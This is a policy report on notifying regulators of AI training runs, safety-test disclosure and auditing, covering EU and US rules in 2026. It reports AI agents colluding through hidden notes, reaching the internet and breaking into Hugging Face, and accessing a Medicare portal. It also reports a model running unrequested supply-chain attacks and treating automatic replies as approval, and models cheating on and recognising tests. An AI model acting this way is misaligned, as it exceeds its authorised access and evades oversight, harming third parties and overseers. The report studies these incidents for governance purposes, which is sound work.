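Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should give the compute estimate in a European notice to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and explain any approximations. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify, but should keep monitoring its compute use throughout training and afterwards.

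Erben and colleagues would ask for a good deal more:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training;
- the share of peak speed the developer expects to achieve, and the number format;
- the assumptions behind the estimate, such as architecture, training method, dataset size and how often chips are likely to fail;
- the shortest and longest likely duration;
- a timetable with milestones and an expected finishing date.

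An official could use those details to plan. If a developer reported 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their ordinary 16-bit speed for 30 to 60 days, the run would take between 1.0 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The official would know roughly how the model compared in size with earlier ones and which month to have testers ready.

No notice at this stage can include measurements of what the finished model can do. It can include a forecast, but under its guidelines the Commission asks for one only from a developer that disputes its model's classification. That developer should provide actual or expected benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how it selected and processed the data, and which tools it expects the model to use. A developer that accepts the classification can leave all of this out. The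 Commission therefore gets its fullest early notices from companies arguing that their model isn't among the most advanced.

Those arguments are hard to make before training, though Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare its planned model with existing ones of similar design. Promising good safeguards won't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, and a model that needs them still belongs in the category.

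Erben and colleagues also mention a proposal by Chan (2024) to make forecasts more useful. The developer would run early tests, use them to predict how the finished model will do on later tests, and show the regulator its predictions before the full run. If the predictions proved inaccurate, the regulator could impose extra requirements, since the developer evidently didn't understand what it was building. Developers would probably predict average scores well and be less accurate about the particular abilities that worry governments.

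### Reporting in stages

Erben and colleagues recommend three reports because no single date suits both preparation and risk assessment. The developer would send the first once it had decided how much compute to allocate, a more detailed one when training was complete, and another when the model was final. Officials would use the first to prepare and the later ones to assess risk.

The European rules already require something close to the first and last of these reports, with a notice and then a model report due by release. The middle report would be new. It would reach the regulator while the developer was still testing the model and adding safeguards, when an official's questions could still lead to changes.

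Even with three reports, the regulator would hear nothing during the run. If a developer sent the first report three weeks before a four-month run, about twenty weeks would pass before the second. Erben and colleagues say that the right timing depends on whether the regulator wants to evaluate a trained model or intervene earlier, and the AI Act doesn't settle which. The gap does no harm if the goal is evaluation, but an official who wanted to step in during training would need updates from the run.

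### A run between two quarterly filings

Under the 2024 US proposal, a 29-day run could fit between two quarterly reports. If a developer decides on such a run on 20 April, just after one filing date, and starts it on 10 May, the first email about it is due on 15 July, five weeks after training ends. Even if BIS sends its questions that day, the answers may not arrive until 14 August.

How often companies would have reported a run before it began depends on what they treated as a plan. BIS wanted them to report runs planned within the next six months, and developers start thinking about infrastructure three to twelve months ahead. If companies counted rough intentions, they would have reported nearly every large run in advance. If they counted only a firm commitment made two weeks before the start, they would have reported a run in advance only when a filing date fell within those two weeks,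 which is about 15% of the time.

The European deadline avoids this problem because the two weeks run from the day the developer knows, whatever the date.

### When training has no single start

All of this assumes a run with a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues expect that assumption to hold less often in future. A developer might keep updating a model indefinitely, so that compute accumulates without the developer committing to a total at any one moment. If a model had already taken 8 × 10^24 operations and the developer added 5 × 10^23 a week, it would pass the European threshold after four weeks of routine updates. For such cases, they would require a developer to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

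Large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model shortens the timetable. The developer already has an architecture and may need fewer trial runs, so the second and third points in the table shrink or disappear. This extra training can also push a model over the threshold late. For a model with 8.5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, the total is 8.6 × 10^24 if post-training makes up 1% of it, as was once typical. If post-training makes up 20%, the estimated share for DeepSeek's R1, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify.

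Outsiders know little about how the leading companies divided their compute in 2026, but those companies had clearly begun to schedule reinforcement learning separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs for several new research models in May and June. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, at what it called significant cost and delay to its research. OpenAI gave no FLOP figures.

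Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it later counts as part of the same model. Companies therefore don't have to send a new notice for every update. It also seems to mean that a developer could notify the Commission of a pre-training run, use as much compute again on reinforcement learning a year later, and not have to send a second notice. The developer would still have to update its documentation and reassess the risks, but the Commission would not necessarily know that a second large run had started.

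### Ability that comes from inference

A model can also become more capable after training if it spends more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

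By this rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used about 27 times its normal inference compute. The studies behind the rule found that ten times more inference was often worth between about 3 and 10 times more pre-training, so the inference needed could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times the normal amount. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. The formula gives about 6 × 10^26, which is close given how rough the rule is.

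Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing, and Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the compute. Extra inference helps most on long tasks and on those with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

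No developer could state inference compute in a notice before training, since it depends on how much users later choose to use. Ord sees a deeper problem with adding it to the threshold, because the rule would then regulate particular uses of a dangerous object rather than the object itself, as a threshold on training compute does. He suggests covering models above 10^26 operations, as well as those above some lower figure, perhaps 10^24, that have had post-training to help them benefit from heavy inference. He admits this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

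Erben and colleagues don't count customers' inference, because the threshold is aimed at developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference by their readiness for use. It describes an emerging view that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but can't support a whole system of regulation.

Inference scaling may also give governments more time. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute per answer, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the chips it has. Ord adds that the first systems to match people at a given job might cost more than hiring people, so officials could see what the systems do before companies adopt them widely.

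He is more worried about inference used during training. His example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search through thousands of possible continuations turned those suggestions into much stronger play. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the stronger play, then ran the search again with the improved network, repeating this cycle over 4.9 million games. After 40 days, the network without search was about as good as a human professional, and with search it was far better than any human.

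Ord isn't sure that the same cycle would work for language models. It might stall early or take years of engineering. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. A notice sent at the start would look the same whether the process later stalled or succeeded. Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

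### Models that stay inside the company

Ord's worry applies to any model that a company uses without releasing it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release, the focus of many companies' safety policies, isn't an adequate way to manage the risk. It points out that pre-release tests suit products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

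A company might use a model with hidden bad tendencies to help build its successors, and lose control of the process. It could also gain a great deal of power from a very capable system that nobody outside the company knows about. Laws that exempt research may miss such models, and it can be hard to say when a model that staff use every day no longer counts as research.

A notice of the training run is useful, at least in principle, because it doesn't depend on release. Officials would know that a large model existed or would soon exist, even if the company never announced it, but they wouldn't know who was using it or for what.

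### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of summer 2026 are a real test case. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

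During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving notes for one another on an internal software service, and some found a way to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In late June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, without the safeguards it applies to released models.

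Within about a day, the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. Some of the test's tasks were so hard that no OpenAI model had solved them, and agents working on these looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

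OpenAI afterwards searched the training records with software that checks a model's written reasoning. It found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also says the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, which fits Ord's point about inference. The same model might have given up sooner with less computation per task.

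Independent evidence covers a narrower period. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt adds in his summary (2026) that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of how the behaviour grew during training comes from OpenAI alone.

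It is unclear whether a regulator would have received a notice of this model. In Europe, it is doubtful that the duty to notify covers a model its developer never meant to sell. Under the American proposal, notification would have depended on whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and on whether reinforcement learning counted as a separate run. If OpenAI had not yet planned the run on 15 April, its next filing would have been due on 15 July, two days after the break-in ended.

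If the notice had arrived in time and included everything Erben and colleagues ask for, officials would have known the number of chips, the expected compute and the finishing date. They could not have learned that the model would look for answers outside its test, because OpenAI didn't know that either. Kolt and colleagues propose a much longer description, which includes what the training rewards. An alert official might have noticed persistence and teamwork among the rewards and asked how OpenAI planned to contain the agents. But both are ordinary things to want from an AI agent, and the question is easier to think of in hindsight.

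A report from the middle of the run could have contained more. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A duty to report unexpected dangerous behaviour soon after discovery, like the one Chaudhry suggests, might have brought this to a regulator about six weeks before the attack. But that would have required the team to recognise what it was seeing and tell the people responsible for reporting, and the news didn't reach them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI told the Commission about the incident directly, before the public knew but after the attack.

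A single notice of a pre-training run may cover models that behave quite differently, because much of a model's behaviour is shaped later, in post-training. On 19 July, agents running on a second unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier activity to regain control of OpenAI's internal software service. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as its forthcoming Astra but had different post-training. If the two models shared a pre-training run, one notice would have covered both.

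Notices might be more useful to investigators after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour. Full investigations could take weeks or months. A dated list of the reinforcement learning runs, filed with a regulator before anything went wrong, would give investigators a starting point that didn't depend on the company's later account. The European notice doesn't provide such a list because it is tied to pre-training.

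### The Medicare portal

In a separate case, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

A notice of the training run would have helped even less here than in the Hugging Face case. The developer could not have named the portal, or even the country, before the model existed. The notice would also have gone to European or American officials, because Australia was not a party to either scheme. Those officials would have had no reason to contact the Australian government on reading that a company planned to use 100,000 chips for two months.

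## What safety test results add to a notice

Once a model exists, tests can show how it behaves, for example whether it can find software flaws and whether it keeps to its task. What a government learns depends on who ran the tests and how much of the test record officials can see.

### A summary, the full record or the model itself

The least a government can receive is the developer's own summary of its safety tests. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that in realistic tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take damaging actions without approval, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. An official can learn from this which model did better, but would need the full results and methods to judge how good the tests were. These include the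 instructions, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place, the computation each attempt could use and the transcripts.

How a test was designed can change what its result means. Six days after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer technical account of the model, it added to the section on alignment. The addition clarified which tests OpenAI had constructed after training, and how a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. Models tend to do well on tests that resemble their training, so readers of the first version might have taken some good results as stronger evidence than they were.

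Even a complete record covers only the questions the developer chose to ask. Officials who test the model themselves, or send an outside evaluator, can set other tasks, ask the developer to switch off the safeguards, and put several models through the same exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra this way and found that it carried out unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's summary may still be accurate, since office work is very different from a hacking exercise. But an official who had read only the summary would probably have expected Astra to do better in both.

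### Reporting results and running tests are different duties

The 2023 American order would have required companies to report the results of their red-team tests, but not to run any. A developer with a large testing team would have had many awkward findings to send to BIS, while one that had hardly tested its model could have complied with a page or two. BIS could have asked why the report was so short, but not demanded results that didn't exist. Companies might therefore have tested less, as Kolt and colleagues feared.

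Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. Deciding which tests are good enough is difficult, because a demanding test can become easy within months.

### Access by agreement in Washington and London

The American government's present route to unreleased models is voluntary. President Trump set it out on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. One was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a framework through which developers could:

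- ask the government whether a model under development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help choose the partners who would get the model early.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

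The designation depends on what a model can do, so the government doesn't have to guess ability from compute. But the government can't run the benchmark without access to the model, and under this framework it gets access only if the developer comes forward. With a compulsory notice, officials would at least know which developers to ask. The benchmark is classified and the order doesn't require a public list of covered models, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the framework works.

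Voluntary testing in the United States began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects the new assessments to build on that work. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as companies that have submitted models to CAISI, though any of them could decide not to submit its next model.

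Britain also relies on agreements. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. The two institutes have worked together since at least late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. In 2026 they also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They needed no agreement with its developer because the model is open-weight. AISI reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

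### What the British institute found in Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. It ran the tests in a simulation with no access to live systems. AISI had OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, switched off.

The unrequested attacks were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed attacking something outside the scope of the test after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It studied a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It used these identities to make harmless contributions and post supportive comments until a simulated reviewer accepted the malicious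 code.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Officials also need the number of runs to judge how precise these percentages are. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both nonzero percentages is 48. The table uses a standard 95% interval to show the range in which each model's true rate would probably lie if there were 48 runs.

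| Model | Share of runs with a completed attack | Attacks, if there were 48 runs | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 14 | 18% to 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 3 | 2% to 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% to 7% |

On that assumption, Astra does attack more often than Sol. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, and "none" would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 never attacks. With several hundred runs, the ranges would be much narrower. An official with the full results can check this quickly.

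AISI also rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

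AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. A model that suspects a test might attack less than it otherwise would, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying it wasn't dangerous. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

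OpenAI already knew that Astra was very capable at hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had broken out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath, and OpenAI rated it "critical", the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework. AISI added evidence about whether Astra would attack when nobody had told it to, and measured three models the same way. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, so good incident reports can lead directly to better tests. AISI says that finding failures nobody has seen before is still unsolved.

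### A network that should have lasted longer

AISI's next published test of Astra was harder. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, which the institute had spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

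GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists reasons for caution. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. On the other hand, bigger budgets or a human helper might have improved the results. The security company Irregular found a limit that Zero Energy had not. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

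AISI's specialists had access to earlier models and still failed to predict how soon a model would compromise the network, so an official with only a FLOP estimate had little chance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up. But its deputy technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

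Building such a test takes much longer than running it. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median pace would take about 21 days even one after another, which fits within the American order's 30 days. Building another Zero Energy would take five months, which is longer than most training runs, so testers who want a new test ready for the next model have to start before its training does. An early notice could help them do that, although they would still have to work out what to build.

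AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public did not learn the results until 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The Prime Minister saw them slightly earlier. OpenAI replied that the released model has stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

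### The model OpenAI didn't release

On the day AISI published its supply-chain results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Punto Informatico links the decision to the behaviour AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra.

No government seems to have had a clear right to those test results. The June framework in Washington is voluntary, and its benchmark measures hacking ability rather than whether a model stays within limits. The British institute could see whatever OpenAI agreed to show it.

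California had the best claim to be told. If staff were using the model, OpenAI's next summary of risks from internal use should have covered it, though possibly months later and only in outline. California's requirement that developers report critical incidents might not have applied, since a bad test result isn't necessarily an incident.

In Europe, OpenAI may have had to give the Commission an estimate of GPT-6.1's training compute, or an earlier notice for the same family of models may have covered it. But test results belong in the Code of Practice's model report, which a signatory must submit only when a model reaches the market, so no report is required for a shelved model.

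A developer that finds a serious problem and holds the model back has to give governments less information than one that releases the model anyway. The missing results could also help in assessing later models. Anyone assessing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would want to know how its predecessor had failed and what had changed since. Requiring developers to report the results of completed tests within a fixed time, whether or not they release the model, would give governments most of this missing information.

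### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model can tell that it is one. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported that recognition of tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at some true rate otherwise. Then

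measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the true rate is 10%, the test will show 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of tests, and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. These distortions are fairly small, but researchers can only count the cases in which a model's written reasoning reveals that it recognised the test, so the true share may be higher. If the model recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be only 1%.

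Disguising the tests better may not solve this. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. OpenAI acknowledges in its Astra summary that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

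### Models that cheat

AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, according to a July 2026 statement by AISI, every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

When a model cheats on tests, its scores are hard to interpret. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to more than 270 (nearly seven 40-hour weeks), depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so neither figure is clearly right. A developer could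 truthfully put either in a summary, and an official would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

Testers also choose how much computation a model may use during a test. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A model may score low only because the tester stopped early, which is one reason to read a test score as a minimum estimate of a model's capability.

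Developers also influence which outside findings reach the public. OpenAI has a better record on early access for testers than common accounts of last-minute testing suggest. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. It also said that outside teams apply their own methods. But it said that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides which findings meet that standard.

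### When testing does the damage

Outside testing has its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and then disclosed it.

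AISI meant the agents to attack only its simulated network, but it gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the instructions listed several systems as out of scope without explaining how the agents could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. AISI has since changed its security arrangements. More government testing would mean more agencies running powerful models with their safeguards off, few of which would have AISI's experience.

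### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present much earlier. It points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose well before any release. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo proposes "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

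Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what they should check. Before a developer continues to build frontier models, it should be able to make four claims:

- training did not reward the model for undermining its developers;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never tried it while staff were using it;
- the company would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

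Ordinary outside testing mainly helps check the second claim. An evaluator needs training records to check the first and logs of internal use to check the third. Checking the fourth requires testing the company's monitoring system as well as the model. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea, since it is one of the groups companies hire for this work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

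Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which raises a question about Accenture's independence. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

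OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He adds that it may satisfy the weaker commitments OpenAI made at the White House.

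Some of the people best placed to inform evaluators may be reluctant to talk to them. In the weeks after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on staff to point out the right documents will find less.

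### The auditors in the White House accord

Embedded evaluators are separate from the auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor examines the company, and a board committee reviews compliance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, so it gives no agency a legal right to read the auditor's findings.

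After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits therefore can't have produced much information yet.

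Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably benefit if auditors had to be accredited, but the question is fair. Under the larger American bills, the government would license the auditors or receive their findings directly.

### Agreeing on the tests

Even with full access to the same model, two evaluators could report very different abilities if one counted cheating by the model as success or allowed ten times as much computation. To make results comparable, a common standard would have to settle how to score cheating, how much computation to allow, which safeguards to switch off, how many runs to make and how to report signs that the model had recognised the test. Companies could still run any other tests they liked.

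Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and publish what they find. It warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the results in their decisions. Published findings would help governments that have no testers of their own, if the evaluators also said what they could not check.

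A common standard also needs tests that developers can't practise on. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark meets that need, but outsiders can't judge whether it measures the right things. One compromise would be to publish the rules and keep the tasks private. Testing institutes from several countries were still working on shared methods when they met in Seoul in July 2026, so developers reporting results that month had a good deal of freedom in how they produced them.

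## Whether false or missing reports can be detected

A developer can break a notification law by understating the size of a run or by not reporting it at all. A regulator can look for understatements by comparing reported figures with other records, but to catch a missing report it first has to find out that the run took place.

Detecting false or missing reports is mainly a European problem for now, since no American law requires notice of a training run. Erben and colleagues review the checks that a regulator could use under the AI Act, most of which depend on information that the regulator doesn't hold.

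| Check | What it observes | Who holds the data | Legal power in the EU | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two counts | Chips and running time; model size and training text | Developer | The Commission can demand it | Mistakes and inconsistent figures |
| Energy records | Electricity used in training | Developer, electricity supplier | The Commission can demand the developer's figure | Whether the chip count is plausible |
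| Cloud usage data | Chips rented, and for how long | Cloud company | Unclear, but the developer can volunteer it | The most compute a customer could have used |
| Customer identification | Who rents large clusters | Cloud company | Unclear | Who could have trained a large model |
| Register of clusters | Location, size and owner | Owners and chip sellers | A compulsory register would probably need a new law | Who could have trained a large model |
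| Satellite and power data | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Largely public or for sale | None needed for public data | Roughly how much computing a site can do |
| Benchmark results | The finished model's abilities | Largely public | None needed | Grounds for asking questions |
| Whistleblowers | What staff saw | Employees and contractors | A reporting channel is open | Possibly direct evidence of a run |
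| Logging on the chip | Traces of the model in a chip's memory | Owner of the chips | Would need new law and international agreement | Near certainty, if the technology existed |

### Comparing the developer's two counts

The easiest check on a declared run is to compare the number of training operations estimated from the model's design with the number estimated from the chips. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible, and therefore as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

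A wide range of discrepancies are larger than the two methods should produce when applied honestly, but too small to fail the study's test. Suppose the estimate based on the chips is 5 × 10^25 operations, about 5.6 times the estimate of 9 × 10^24 based on the model's design. Only the first estimate is above the European threshold. The regulator would have to ask how many chips the developer used, what share of their peak speed it achieved, and how much work it had to repeat after failures.

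Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation, training time and energy used to train each model, even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 91 lets the European Commission request those documents, so the Commission can question a developer that has sent no notice because it puts its model just below the threshold.

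Differences between good-faith estimates matter most for models near the notification threshold. One method might put a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 8.5 × 10^24, and the other might put it at 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, so two honest developers with identical runs could reach opposite conclusions about whether to notify.

A gap of more than a factor of ten can also have an innocent cause. If a developer applied the six-operations rule to a large reinforcement learning run and left out the data the model generated for itself, the difference between its two counts could look like fraud.

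The main weakness is that both figures come from the developer. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them won't expose deliberate fraud, though comparing figures from several developers would help a little. If one company claimed to need far less compute than its rivals for a similar design, the regulator would know to look more closely at that company. Open-weight models are somewhat easier to check, because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters, but the regulator must still trust the developer's figure for the amount of training text.

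### Energy records

The regulator can make a third estimate from electricity use. On the rough assumption that an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, a cluster of 100,000 running for 29 days would use about 97 gigawatt-hours. If the cluster's electricity records showed 200 gigawatt-hours over the same period, either the run was larger than the developer declared or the chips were also doing other work.

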